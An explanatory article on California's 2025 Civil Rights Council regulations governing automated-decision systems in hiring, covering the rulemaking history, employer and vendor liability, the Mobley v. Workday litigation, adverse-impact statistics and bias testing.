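# California's Civil Rights Council rules on automated decision systems in hiring

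## The Civil Rights Council and how the rules were made

Since 1 October 2025, California's employment discrimination regulations have explicitly covered software that employers use to recruit, screen, rank and reject people. The Civil Rights Council, the state body that wrote the rules, calls such software an automated-decision system, which it defines as a computational process that makes a decision about an employment benefit, such as a job, or helps a person make one. The definition can cover a program that searches résumés for particular terms, an online game that measures reaction time, or a tool that analyzes facial expressions in a video interview.

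The rules amend existing regulations under the Fair Employment and Housing Act (FEHA), California's main statute against discrimination in employment and housing. FEHA prohibits employment discrimination and harassment because of a person's race, color, national origin, ancestry, religious creed, sex, gender, gender identity or expression, sexual orientation, marital status, age, physical or mental disability, medical condition, genetic information, reproductive health decision-making, or veteran or military status. These protections apply whether a manager or a computer rejects the applicant, and much of the argument over the rules has been about how far they go beyond that principle.

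### Who writes, approves and enforces the regulations

The Legislature passed FEHA, and only the Legislature can change it. Section 12935(a) of the state's Government Code lets the Civil Rights Council (the Council) adopt regulations that implement the statute. The Council is a small body of appointed members who meet in public and rely on the staff of the Civil Rights Department (the Department). Enforcement belongs to the Department. It investigates complaints, and FEHA requires it to bring civil actions, according to the digest of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1018* (2025), a bill on automated decisions. (In 2021 and 2022 the two bodies still went by older names, the Fair Employment and Housing Council and the Department of Fair Employment and Housing.)

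A regulation adopted by the Council takes effect only after the Office of Administrative Law, a separate state agency, approves the text and the Secretary of State publishes it, as Fisher Phillips' *California Regulators Adopt New Discrimination Rules For Automated-Decision Systems* (2025) explained. Because a regulation can interpret a statute but cannot expand it, business groups that said these rules went further than FEHA were questioning the Council's power to adopt them as well as the rules' cost.

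### Disparate treatment and adverse impact

One of the two ideas used throughout the regulations is disparate treatment, which means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. An employer does this if it sets its résumé software to discard every applicant over 50, just as it would if a recruiter discarded those résumés by hand.

Adverse impact, also called disparate impact, is disproportionate harm to a protected group from a practice that is neutral on its face, whatever the employer's motive. Suppose an online application ranks people by the hours they can work. Every applicant answers the same question, but those who keep a Sabbath or need regular medical treatment rank lower. The California Civil Rights Council's *Initial Statement of Reasons*, its official explanation of the first formal text, identifies ranking by schedule as a possible source of adverse impact. An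 employer may still defend such a practice by showing business necessity, meaning that the practice is job-related and the business needs it.

The legal concept of disparate impact is much older than automated hiring software. Seven worker and civil rights groups reminded the Council of this in a 2024 letter, TechEquity's *Proposed Modifications to Employment Regulations Regarding Algorithmic Decisionmaking Tools*. The letter quotes the California Supreme Court's decision in *Guz v. Bechtel National* (2000), which describes a neutral practice with no manifest relationship to job requirements that "had a disproportionate adverse effect on members of the protected class."

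### From the 2021 hearing to October 2025

The Council began with a public hearing on algorithms and bias on 30 April 2021. Experts told it that employers commonly used algorithmic tools at every stage of hiring, from finding applicants to analyzing their interviews. According to the California Fair Employment and Housing Council's *Meeting of March 25, 2022 Minutes* (2022), Kevin Kish, the Department's director, recalled that the speakers had strongly encouraged the Department to treat these systems as mechanisms for making decisions that civil rights law already covered, rather than as a new phenomenon. Councilmember Hellen Hong said the drafting subcommittee had taken guidance from that advice.

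The form of the rules reflects this advice. The Council proposed adding language throughout its existing regulations on national origin, sex, pregnancy, marital status, religion, disability and age, rather than writing a separate code for artificial intelligence. The proposed language clarifies that a practice already unlawful remains unlawful when an employer carries it out through an automated-decision system.

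The first public draft appeared on 15 March 2022, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California FEHC Proposes Sweeping Regulations Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). About 60 members of the public attended the Council's workshop on it ten days later. One councilmember, Dara Schur, wanted less technical language and more consultation with technology developers. Another, Dale Brodsky, asked whether the meeting opened the 45-day public comment period. It did not, because the text was still a working draft. Employers' lawyers Paretti, Ray and colleagues (2022) warned in *California Fair Employment & Housing Council Proposes Sweeping Regulation of Automated Decision-making* that the draft would "dramatically expand" the liability of employers and of the vendors that sell or run screening tools.

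The California Civil Rights Council started the formal process more than two years later, on 17 May 2024, when it published its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2024) with a proposed text and the Initial Statement of Reasons. It invited comments until 18 July and held a public hearing that day at the law school of the University of California, Berkeley. Business and worker groups spoke at the hearing. The Council's *Minutes from Council Meeting on July 18, 2024* (2024) also record that members of the Ambedkar King Study Circle asked for an explicit ban on caste discrimination and for tests of whether hiring tools infer caste from applicants' last names. A speaker from an association of state employees with disabilities said that blind applicants and those with low vision may need extra help to complete an automated interview.

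The Council then revised the text twice. It approved the first modified text unanimously on 17 October 2024 and took comments until 18 November. It published the second on 7 February 2025 and took comments until 24 February. The version that went to the final vote was the California Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025), dated 17 March. Its title suggests that the Council changed nothing after the February comments.

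The California Civil Rights Council voted unanimously for the rules on 21 March 2025. The whole meeting, including other business, lasted about 28 minutes, according to the Council's *Minutes from Council Meeting on March 21, 2025* (2025). Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, then expected the rules to take effect on 1 July. But the Office of Administrative Law did not approve them until 27 June, and they took effect on 1 October 2025, nearly four and a half years after the first hearing.

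The text of the rules narrowed between proposal and approval. In May 2024, the California Civil Rights Department's *Civil Rights Council Releases Proposed Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2024) said that using an automated decision system "is a violation" of state law if it harms people based on protected characteristics. By June 2025, the department's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) had softened this to "may violate." In *California Approves Landmark AI Employment Regulations*, Waddell, Rosenquist and colleagues (2025), of the employers' law firm Littler, judged the final rules "less burdensome than the original draft."

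### What the Council relied on

In the Initial Statement of Reasons the Council explained, provision by provision, why it thought each change necessary. It also listed six documents on which it had relied. Four date from 2022:

- the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*;
- a report on bias in artificial intelligence from the National Institute of Standards and Technology;
- guidance on hiring software and disability from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law against private employers;
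- guidance on the same subject from the US Department of Justice.

The other two were the recording of the 2021 hearing and a December 2020 federal executive order on the government's own use of artificial intelligence. For adverse impact, the Council also consulted the Uniform Guidelines, the 1978 federal guidelines on employee selection. They define it as a "substantially different rate of selection" that disadvantages members of a race, sex or ethnic group. The Council extended the idea to every characteristic that FEHA protects.

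One of the two pieces of agency guidance has been taken offline. In January 2025, President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on artificial intelligence and ordered a review of the policies that agencies had adopted under it. The EEOC then removed its May 2022 disability guidance from its website, along with a May 2023 document on adverse impact, as Cooley's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025) reported. This happened before the Council's final vote. The National Law Review's *The Federal Government Quietly Removed Its AI Hiring Guidance* (2026) found the disability guidance still missing on 21 March 2026. The Justice Department's counterpart, *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and Disability Discrimination in Hiring*, was still online in July 2026 and still referred readers to the EEOC document for more detail.

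The loss of the federal guidance has little effect on the legal basis for California's rules. The Council's authority comes from FEHA, and it had used the guidance mainly for definitions and illustrations. The EEOC definition of artificial intelligence that it followed, for instance, was itself based on a 2020 act of Congress. The guidance was also never binding. A lawyer who represents management told Law360 that the federal agencies had basically been saying that existing laws apply when employers use these tools.

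The prospect of federal enforcement has changed more. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that the EEOC has also eliminated the jobs of many in-house statisticians and labor economists, whom it needs to develop and litigate claims of unintentional discrimination by hiring software. A California applicant with such a claim now has more reason to turn to the state.

The Council's answers to its critics belong in a second document, the Final Statement of Reasons, which it said it would post on its webpage once complete. It said it would respond in the rulemaking file to written comments on each modified text. Readers can also judge how the Council received an objection by whether the next draft changed.

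### Clarification or new burden

The Council maintained throughout that the rules clarify existing law "without imposing any new burdens," as the Initial Statement of Reasons put it, and it based its economic findings on this position. In its May 2024 notice, the Council found that the rules would cost a representative business nothing beyond what existing law already imposed and would not affect small businesses. It also predicted lower litigation costs because everyone would understand their obligations better. Bloomberg Law's *AI Hiring Bias Rules Adopted By California Civil Rights Board* (2025) reported that Council members repeated at the final vote that they were not creating new law. They left it to the Legislature to decide how much liability AI developers should bear.

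Ashley Hoffman of the California Chamber of Commerce told the July 2024 hearing that the proposals broadened existing law, that the draft definition of adverse impact would let people sue on grounds that courts did not recognize, and that elected legislators might be better placed to deal with the subject. Hoffman also feared that the proposals could conflict with rules the state's privacy agency was drafting. The Society for Human Resource Management worried that the regulations might discourage employers from using tools that, used well, could reduce bias in hiring.

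The US Chamber of Commerce objected in *California Civil Rights Council 2 24 25* (Richards, 2025) that the Council had allowed only fifteen days to study the second modified text before its meeting, which it said was too few for businesses to give an informed view. It also questioned the Council's legal authority and said the Council had skipped a proper fiscal and economic analysis and ignored the risk of a surge in lawsuits against vendors.

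The Chamber had a weak case on the fifteen days. The California Civil Rights Council's *Notice of Second Modification to Text of Proposed Modifications to Employment Regulations* (2025) gave seventeen days for comment, two more than the minimum the Council had promised for any modified text, and the final vote came six weeks after publication. The first formal text had been open for two months. The California Civil Rights Council's *Notice of First Modification to Text of Proposed Modifications to Employment Regulations* (2024) explains that the Council chose to allow 30 days for the October text, where fifteen is typical. The February comment period was short by comparison, but it came at the end of a long process in which the Chamber had already filed comments.

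The complaint about economic analysis is harder to dismiss, though it depends on the larger disagreement over whether the rules add anything to existing law. If they don't, there is no new cost to estimate. The Council had a strong basis for the general principle, since FEHA never exempted decisions that an employer makes with software. Some of the details that look new also came from elsewhere. For example, the Legislature had already lengthened the retention period for employment records to four years in a 2021 statute. But in its notice, the Council described the rules as an action that "clarifies, makes specific, and supplements" existing regulations, and acknowledged that no earlier regulation expressly addressed automated-decision systems. A company that had never thought of its ranking software's output as an employment record would have to start saving it. Even if the duty already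 existed, the work would be new to that company, and a finding of no cost "beyond existing law" does not measure it. Waddell and colleagues counted several new compliance requirements even in the final version.

Worker and civil rights groups broadly supported the project. In a joint letter in November 2024, seven of them, including the California Employment Lawyers Association, a grocery workers' union council and the Greenlining Institute, said the drafts "continue to take positive steps" and shared the Council's aim of clarifying how existing law covers new technology. They mostly asked for revisions in keeping with that aim. They requested the courts' wording where they thought a definition required more of a worker than the courts do, or where they thought the Council had misread a California Supreme Court decision on who counts as an employer's agent. The employers' lobby also appealed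 to existing law, but the two sides disagreed about what it was.

A few advocates wanted more than clarification. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, asked the Council to make employers disclose their use of automated decision systems, let applicants opt out, and conduct bias audits or impact assessments before deployment, according to the California Civil Rights Council's *Minutes from Council Meeting on October 17, 2024* (2025). Such general duties would have been hard to reconcile with the Council's insistence that it was adding no burdens.

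At the March 2025 vote, Hoffman thanked the Council for taking up some of the California Chamber's suggestions and said concerns remained. Ken Wang of the employment lawyers' association also thanked the Council, and urged it to keep watching the technology and consider updating the rules as the tools change.

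## Which hiring tools are covered and which companies are liable

Section 11008.1 of the regulations defines an automated-decision system as software that makes or facilitates a decision about an "employment benefit," a broad term that includes hiring, promotion, pay, selection for training that leads to a job, and any other favorable condition of work. The software need not involve artificial intelligence and can rely on ordinary statistics or a fixed set of rules.

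### Applying the definition to four tools

The rules clearly cover software that ranks résumés, even if a person makes the final choice. Suppose software scores 400 applications against a job description and a recruiter reads the top 30. The software is covered because its ranking facilitates the recruiter's decision. The California Civil Rights Council also listed résumé screening among the examples in its March 2025 text.

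Targeted job advertising is on the same list of examples. An employer that pays a platform to show a warehouse job only to people under 35 is using a covered system before anyone has applied. It is less clear who could sue. Under the regulations, anyone who can prove that a discriminatory practice deterred them from applying counts as an applicant, but a person who never saw the advertisement may struggle to prove that.

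Video interview software is an automated-decision system if it scores candidates by analyzing their facial expressions, word choice or voice. A platform that only stores the video for a recruiter to watch is closer to data storage, which the definition excludes.

The definition also excludes spreadsheets, word processors, map navigation, web hosting, firewalls, spam filters, spellcheckers, calculators, databases and similar technologies, but only if they do "not make a decision regarding an employment benefit." A spreadsheet that a recruiter uses to keep interview notes is excluded. If the recruiter adds a formula that marks everyone with less than five years' experience as rejected, and nobody reviews the rejections, the spreadsheet has made a decision and is no longer excluded.

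The general definition covers software that makes or facilitates a decision, but spreadsheets are excluded as long as they do not make one. A spreadsheet that adds up weighted scores and sorts the candidates, but leaves the choice to a manager, may therefore fall outside the definition, even though a commercial ranker doing the same arithmetic would be covered. The difference may matter little in a discrimination case, because section 11009(f) also prohibits discriminatory "selection criteria," whether or not a computer applies them.

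### Objections to the definition

The California Civil Rights Council's *Proposed Modifications to Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems*, the formal text of May 2024, defined these systems more loosely. The definition covered any process that made or facilitated a decision "that impacts applicants or employees." Its only exclusions were word processors, spreadsheets and map navigation, and these were unconditional. The Council explained in its Initial Statement of Reasons that people don't develop or use these common programs to automate employment decisions.

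The Future of Privacy Forum (2024), a nonprofit, objected that the proposed definition was much broader than those in related California measures. The state privacy agency's draft rules, for example, applied to technology that "substantially" facilitated a human decision, and a pending bill applied to systems that were a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision. The same hiring tool could therefore fall under one set of state rules but not another.

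The Council then tied the definition to employment benefits and lengthened the list of excluded software. Most of the added items, from web hosting to calculators, match the privacy agency's draft almost word for word, and the Forum had compared that draft with the Council's in its comments. But the Council did not add the word "substantial." The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (2024), a partly company-funded think tank within the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, still found the revised definition "unduly broad." It wanted the definition to cover only processes with a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether someone gets a job.

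A threshold for how much a tool must influence a decision would have let employers argue that a recruiter only glanced at the score, which a rejected applicant could hardly disprove. Broad coverage affects employers' record-keeping more than their position in court, since they must save the data from even a tool with slight influence, but someone who sues still has to show that the tool discriminated.

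### The employer's own liability

FEHA's ban on employment discrimination applies to employers that regularly employ five or more people. Part-time workers, people on leave and employees outside California all count towards the five. A shop with three daily workers and two who share a position on alternate days has five employees, though no more than four work on any one day. The ban also covers state and local government bodies of any size, but generally not nonprofit religious organizations.

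An employer can be liable for discrimination even when someone else does the screening. Under section 11009(b), it is liable for the discriminatory acts of its supervisors, managers and agents within the scope of their relationship with it. This follows an old common law rule that people are liable for what others do on their behalf. Section 11009(f) separately prohibits the employer from using a system that discriminates, subject to any available defense. An employer that rents a biased ranking tool can therefore be liable without knowing how the tool works.

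In its Initial Statement of Reasons, the California Civil Rights Council said that one reason to count companies that supply automated decision services as agents is that employers often cannot check a vendor's algorithms. It cited a Texas case in which a school district used a vendor's algorithms to score teachers but could not check the scores because the vendor treated the algorithms as trade secrets.

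### Agents and the Raines decision

Section 11008(b) defines an agent as any person who acts for an employer, directly or indirectly, in a function employers traditionally perform or in any other activity FEHA regulates. Recruiting, screening, hiring and decisions about pay or leave can all qualify, including when the agent uses an automated-decision system. The regulation also treats an agent as an "employer", so rejected applicants can sue both the company that screened them and the one that was hiring.

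The California Supreme Court established this direct liability in *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks Medical Group* (2023). Kristina Raines's job offer depended on a medical screening that U.S. Healthworks carried out for the employer. The employer withdrew the offer after she declined to answer a question on the health questionnaire, and she sued U.S. Healthworks. The court held that a business acting as an employer's agent can be directly liable under FEHA if it has at least five employees and carries out FEHA-regulated activities for the employer.

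The Council's definition of an agent has no minimum number of employees. Read alone, it would treat a three-person startup that screens applicants for a hospital chain as an "employer." This is consistent with *Raines*, which left open whether smaller agents could be liable. FEHA's definition of an employer also includes agents without setting a minimum size for them. But a regulation cannot expand the statute, so a very small vendor could argue that the Legislature meant the five-employee minimum to protect small businesses whether they act as employers or as agents, and a court would have to decide.

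TechEquity and six other worker and civil rights groups told the Council in November 2024 that it had misread *Raines* in a different way. The Council's October 2024 draft defined agents by the functions that employers traditionally perform, a test from federal appeals courts. The groups pointed out that the California court had used the federal decisions only as guides, and that its own rule concerned activities regulated by FEHA. The Council kept the federal test and added the state one as an alternative. A company can therefore be an agent even if its software does something that employers didn't traditionally do.

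### What changed for software vendors

Between May 2024 and March 2025 the Council narrowed or removed much of the wording aimed at companies that make and sell hiring tools.

| Provision | May 2024 proposal | March 2025 text |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Includes third parties that provide hiring services or administer automated-decision systems for an employer's use | Includes anyone who performs a traditional employer function or another FEHA-regulated activity for an employer |
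| Employment agency | Anyone paid to identify, screen or procure applicants | Anyone paid to procure applicants, employees or opportunities to work |
| Aiding and abetting | Prohibitions extend to designing, developing, advertising, selling, providing or using a system that discriminates | Prohibitions extend to practices that someone carries out through a system |

A service that searches online profiles and supplies candidates to an employer for a fee is still an employment agency. A service that only screens existing applicants no longer is, though it may well be the employer's agent.

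Section 11020, on aiding and abetting, applies to anyone, not only employers and agents. It prohibits helping someone do what is "known to constitute unlawful employment discrimination," inciting or coercing someone to discriminate, and advertising a job on a prohibited basis. In 2024 the California Civil Rights Council said it intended these prohibitions to apply to the designers, developers, advertisers and vendors of systems that discriminate. The March 2025 text does not mention those companies.

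A vendor that only sells software can still be liable for aiding and abetting, depending largely on what it knows. If a customer asks for a filter that removes women and the vendor builds it, the vendor has knowingly helped. Its liability is less clear if it learns that its ordinary product rejects older applicants more often. Since business necessity can justify an adverse impact, the vendor could know about the disparity without knowing that any particular customer is breaking the law.

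Whether the vendor is also an agent depends on what it does for the employer. A company that runs a ranking program on each application and sends back a shortlist is screening applicants on the employer's behalf, while one that sells a program for the employer to install, configure and run has a good argument that it is not an agent. The regulations have no specific test for arrangements in between.

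The Future of Privacy Forum had asked for a test for developer liability based on the developer's involvement, control and influence. It argued that bias can come from the employer's data or methods, and gave the example of Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that bought off-the-shelf facial recognition to prevent theft. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission held Rite Aid responsible for discriminatory results because the company had used poor images, deployed the system more in areas with larger minority populations and failed to monitor it. The case shows that a buyer can cause discrimination with a tool it did not build, but the FTC did not decide whether the vendor was also at fault.

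TechEquity and other worker groups asked the Council to restore a record-keeping duty for vendors that it had deleted. They said that developers are often best placed to understand how their tools work, and the Council had made much the same point in 2024.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley brought the best-known lawsuit over vendor liability before the Council's rules existed, mostly under federal law. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday, a California company whose software many employers use to process job applications. He alleged that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and that every employer had turned him down. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. He blamed Workday's screening tools, which he said discriminated by race, age and disability.

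The court dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024. He had called Workday an employment agency but had not alleged enough about its role in finding workers, according to Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024). He also had not alleged whether the tools applied the employers' criteria, Workday's own algorithms or both. The court let him file again, this time on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent.

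The theory that Workday could be liable as its customers' agent survived a motion to dismiss in July 2024. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin reasoned that federal discrimination laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. According to the complaint, Workday's customers had delegated to its software the traditional job of rejecting candidates or moving them forward. Lin wrote that treating software differently from human decision-makers would "potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era."

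Lin also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that deliberately builds a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges, without the knowledge of the employers who use it. The lawyer acknowledged that an employer would have to know what was happening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that without agent liability, nobody would be liable in that case.

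The order also gave an example of a vendor that would not be an agent, which the Future of Privacy Forum quoted to the Council six days later. If an employer sorts people by birth date in a spreadsheet and filters out everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet does not contribute to the hiring decision. The maker of a ranking tool that the employer runs itself is harder to classify, because the maker does not handle the applications but its software does contribute to the decision.

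Mobley lost on several other points, according to the synopsis of the published opinion, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024). Lin again rejected the employment agency theory, because Mobley had not adequately alleged that Workday finds candidates for employers, as an employment agency does. She also dismissed the intentional discrimination claims and the only FEHA claim, which was for aiding and abetting.

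None of this established that Workday's tools discriminate, because on a motion to dismiss a court assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they support a plausible legal claim. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's May 2025 *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* did not establish discrimination either. It let the federal age claim proceed on behalf of a group. It also allowed Mobley to notify other applicants in a similar position, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reported.

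### Applicants outside California

FEHA became central to the case in November 2025, a few weeks after the Council's rules took effect, when Mobley asked to add three plaintiffs and new FEHA claims of sex, race and age discrimination (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). Workday argued that the plaintiffs who lived outside California could not rely on the state's law.

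On 6 March 2026, Judge Lin agreed that the complaint lacked facts tying these plaintiffs to California, but she let them amend it. She also held that job applicants can bring adverse-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. She dismissed a disability claim by a plaintiff with cancer and asthma, who had not alleged that the tools could detect those conditions. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, the employment lawyer Bussing summed up the order as "not much, carry on" and expected the plaintiffs to add the missing facts.

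The next complaint alleged that Workday designed, developed, maintained and controlled its tools from its California headquarters, and that applications were screened and rejected there too. Workday did not challenge that assertion, according to HR Dive. On 22 June 2026, Lin let the FEHA claims proceed.

Workday had argued that, as an agent, it could be liable only if its customers were. Lin rejected this, Maatman and colleagues explain, because under *Raines* an agent is directly liable for its own FEHA-regulated activities. She also held that applying California law to conduct in California is not extraterritorial, wherever the applicant lives. On this reasoning, a California vendor could be liable under FEHA to someone in Ohio who applied to an Ohio company, even if FEHA did not apply to that company. At a hearing a week earlier, Lin had called Workday's position "odd" because it seemed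 to expose Workday to the laws of every state and country where people apply for jobs.

The Council's regulations have a similar geographic rule for employees. Those outside California count towards the five-employee threshold, but FEHA generally protects them only if the unlawful conduct took place in California or someone there ratified it. The June ruling does not appear to depend on the new regulations. Maatman and colleagues trace its FEHA reasoning to *Raines* and do not mention the Council's rules, and many of the rejections in the case came years before October 2025. The ruling suggests that much of the liability that California-based vendors worried about during the rulemaking already existed under FEHA.

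In the same order, the court revived the disability claim because the plaintiff now alleged that hiring tools can detect medical leave and patterns of treatment. It struck out a new theory that Workday had discriminated in hiring its own staff, because the plaintiffs did not have permission to add it. On 6 July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the federal age question. As of late July 2026, that was the latest ruling in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, which tracks the case, and the court had not decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

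## Testing a hiring tool and defending its use

The central prohibition, section 11009(f), bars employers from using an automated-decision system or selection criteria that discriminate on a basis FEHA protects, "subject to any available defense." Selection criteria include qualification standards, employment tests and proxies. The section protects individual applicants as well as groups.

The May 2024 proposal named disparate treatment and adverse impact separately, but the final text uses only the word "discriminates." Both remain unlawful, but applicants prove them differently. For disparate treatment, an applicant must show that a protected characteristic was a "substantial motivating factor" in the rejection. It need not be the only cause, but it must be more than a remote or trivial one. If a software setting discards everyone over 50, the setting is itself the evidence, and the applicant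 doesn't need the statistics that an adverse impact case usually starts with.

### The steps of an adverse impact case

The applicant must first show a disparity. Section 11017(e) uses the Uniform Guidelines' test of a substantially different selection rate. In May 2024 the California Civil Rights Council proposed its own definition, which covered any neutral practice that screens out, ranks or prioritizes people on a protected basis, however small the difference. The Council later dropped this definition, which the California Chamber of Commerce had objected to, and the final text has only the word "Reserved" in its place.

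The employer then has to show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The regulations explain this standard most fully for criminal records. A policy on convictions must have a demonstrable relationship to successful performance and must measure fitness for the specific position, not merely "evaluate the person in the abstract." A hiring tool that gives everyone a general score for "potential" would have trouble meeting that standard.

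Even if the employer succeeds, the applicant can win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would serve the employer's goals equally well. The 2024 proposal for section 11009(f) would have required the employer to show, as part of its defense, that no such alternative existed. That is hard to prove when a developer can train many slightly different versions of the same model. The final section refers to "any available defense" without assigning this burden. Where the regulations do assign it, as for criminal records and for height and weight requirements, the applicant has to prove that the alternative exists.

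### The four-fifths rule in numbers

For the first step, the Uniform Guidelines use a rule of thumb that federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose a timed logic game that screens applicants for a dispatcher's job advances 200 of the 400 applicants in group A (50%) and 60 of the 200 in group B (30%). Dividing 30% by 50% gives an impact ratio of 0.6, well below 0.8.

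A two-proportion test checks whether chance could easily explain the gap. It divides the difference between the two rates by the amount that such differences typically vary by chance, using the combined selection rate of 260 out of 600, or 43.3%:

z = (0.50 − 0.30) / √(0.433 × 0.567 × (1/400 + 1/200)) ≈ 4.7

By convention, a z of 1.96 or more counts as statistically significant. If the game treated both groups alike, a gap this large would occur about three times in a million. The table compares this result with those for a much smaller pool and a much larger one.

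| Group A advanced | Group B advanced | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 of 400 (50%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.6 | 4.7 |
| 10 of 20 (50%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 5,000 of 10,000 (50%) | 4,500 of 10,000 (45%) | 0.9 | 7.1 |

In the small pool the ratio is still 0.6, but chance alone would produce a gap that size roughly three times in ten. If two more people in group B had advanced, the rates would have been equal. Thirty applicants are too few for the low z to show that the tool has no adverse impact. In the large pool the gap is almost certainly real, yet the ratio passes the four-fifths rule. Under the Guidelines, a large difference based on small numbers may not count as adverse impact, and a smaller one may count if it is both statistically and practically significant.

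The ratio also depends on which outcome the employer counts. If a tool advances 90% of one group and 75% of another, the ratio is 0.83 and the tool passes, although it rejects the second group two and a half times as often.

Neither measure shows why the rates differ or whether the game predicts good dispatching. The employer would need other evidence for that, such as a comparison of past scores with later job performance. An applicant might then show that, without the time limit, the game predicts performance just as well and group B's rate rises to 45%.

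The numbers also depend on which stage of the hiring process is measured. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, distinguishes a hiring tool's technical behavior from the outcomes of the whole process. A ranking tool might pass on its own while recruiters pick unevenly from its shortlist. The reverse can also happen. Under section 11016(d), the entire screening process is open to review for discrimination, whatever internal safeguards the employer has. Applicant data can also miss disparities in who sees a job advertisement, because selection rates don't include people who never saw it. The same audit cites 2021 research by Imana and colleagues, who found that an advertising platform's own optimization can reproduce gender disparities between occupations, whatever audience the advertiser chose.

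### Anti-bias testing

The regulations do not require employers to test for bias, but testing is relevant to discrimination claims, as CalChamber explains in its guide for employers, *What Employers Should Know About Automated-Decision System (ADS) Regulations Starting Oct 1*. Waddell and colleagues were wrong to write in their summary that the regulations "require anti-bias testing."

Under section 11009(f), "evidence, or the lack of evidence," of anti-bias testing or similar efforts is relevant to any claim or defense. The quality, efficacy, recency and scope of those efforts are also relevant, as are their results and the employer's response to them. A three-year-old test of an earlier version of the tool would be weak on recency, and a test that covered only sex would be of little use in a case about race.

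The 2024 proposal mentioned testing only after describing the employer's defense, as something "relevant to this inquiry." The California Civil Rights Council said then that it was clarifying what evidence might support a defense. Under the final wording, applicants can also use evidence of testing or point to its absence. Fisher Phillips thought other guidance might already have implied this, but said it was now clear that a failure to test can count against an employer. Inside Privacy's *Navigating California's New and Emerging AI Employment Regulations* gave employers the same warning.

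The rules do not require employers to test their hiring tools. An employer that has never tested a fair tool has broken no rule, and an applicant who proves only that the employer did no testing has not proved discrimination. But the rules do put pressure on employers to test, which is why Bloomberg Government's *California AI Job Bias Rules Carry 'Backdoor' Mandate for Audits* described them as an indirect mandate. Testing may be hard to arrange. Jang, quoted in the article, doubted that there were enough credible outside auditors and advised employers to find out how their vendors test their own systems. Vendors' answers may vary a good deal. When Raghavan and colleagues reviewed 18 vendors of pre-employment assessments in 2020, they found large differences in how the vendors validated their products and how much attention they paid to adverse impact.

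Testing can also hurt an employer by creating evidence that would not otherwise exist. Suppose the dispatcher's employer runs the calculation above in January, finds a ratio of 0.6, and keeps using the game all year. An applicant who obtains the January report has most of the evidence needed for the first step of a discrimination case, along with proof that the employer knew about the disparity.

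That is a weak reason not to test, though. The disparity exists whether or not the employer measures it, and because employers must keep their applicants' data and the tool's outputs, an applicant's statistician can do the same calculation later. The employer would then face both the disparity and the "lack of evidence" of testing. Testing is most dangerous for an employer that ignores the results. It is also uncomfortable for one that finds a disparity but sincerely believes the tool is job-related. That employer may lawfully keep using the tool, but by the time it receives the test results, it should have its evidence of job-relatedness ready and have looked for alternatives.

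Passing a bias test does not guarantee that an employer will avoid liability, because the rules contain no safe harbor for tested tools. They also do not specify how much weight courts should give a test. A bias test can help show that there was no disparity or that the employer did not mean to discriminate, but if a disparity is proven, the test cannot show that the tool measures anything relevant to the job.

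### What four million applications showed

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Stanford University, provides the largest body of evidence on how such a tool behaves in use. It uses records of 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. One vendor, pymetrics, screened all of the applications.

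Applicants to these employers played 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed, willingness to take risks and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. Applicants who scored above 0.5 received a recommendation. About 42% of applications did not receive one and were unlikely to advance.

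When the researchers pooled all the applications, the tool passed the four-fifths rule. It recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, so the lowest rate was 90% of the highest. Researchers from pymetrics had earlier reported a similar result.

Bommasani and colleagues then examined each position separately, since the Uniform Guidelines measure impact job by job. They counted a position as having adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant, and they corrected for the false positives that hundreds of separate tests would produce. They found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of the 772 positions with enough data, and against Asian applicants in 5.3% of 883. Without the correction, the figures were 17.6% and 8.5%. These positions received 26% of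 all applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants. If the tool had recommended Black and Asian applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

Pooling results across jobs can hide bias. The researchers give the example of an imaginary tool that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, but could still recommend men and women at the same overall rate. A California employer can therefore learn little about the job it is filling from a vendor's reassuring figure for all its clients together. An audit under New York City's hiring law may not help either, because the city's guidance appears to let vendors merge data from several employers. A vendor's attempt to remove bias while building the tool is also not enough,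 since pymetrics tried to do so with every model.

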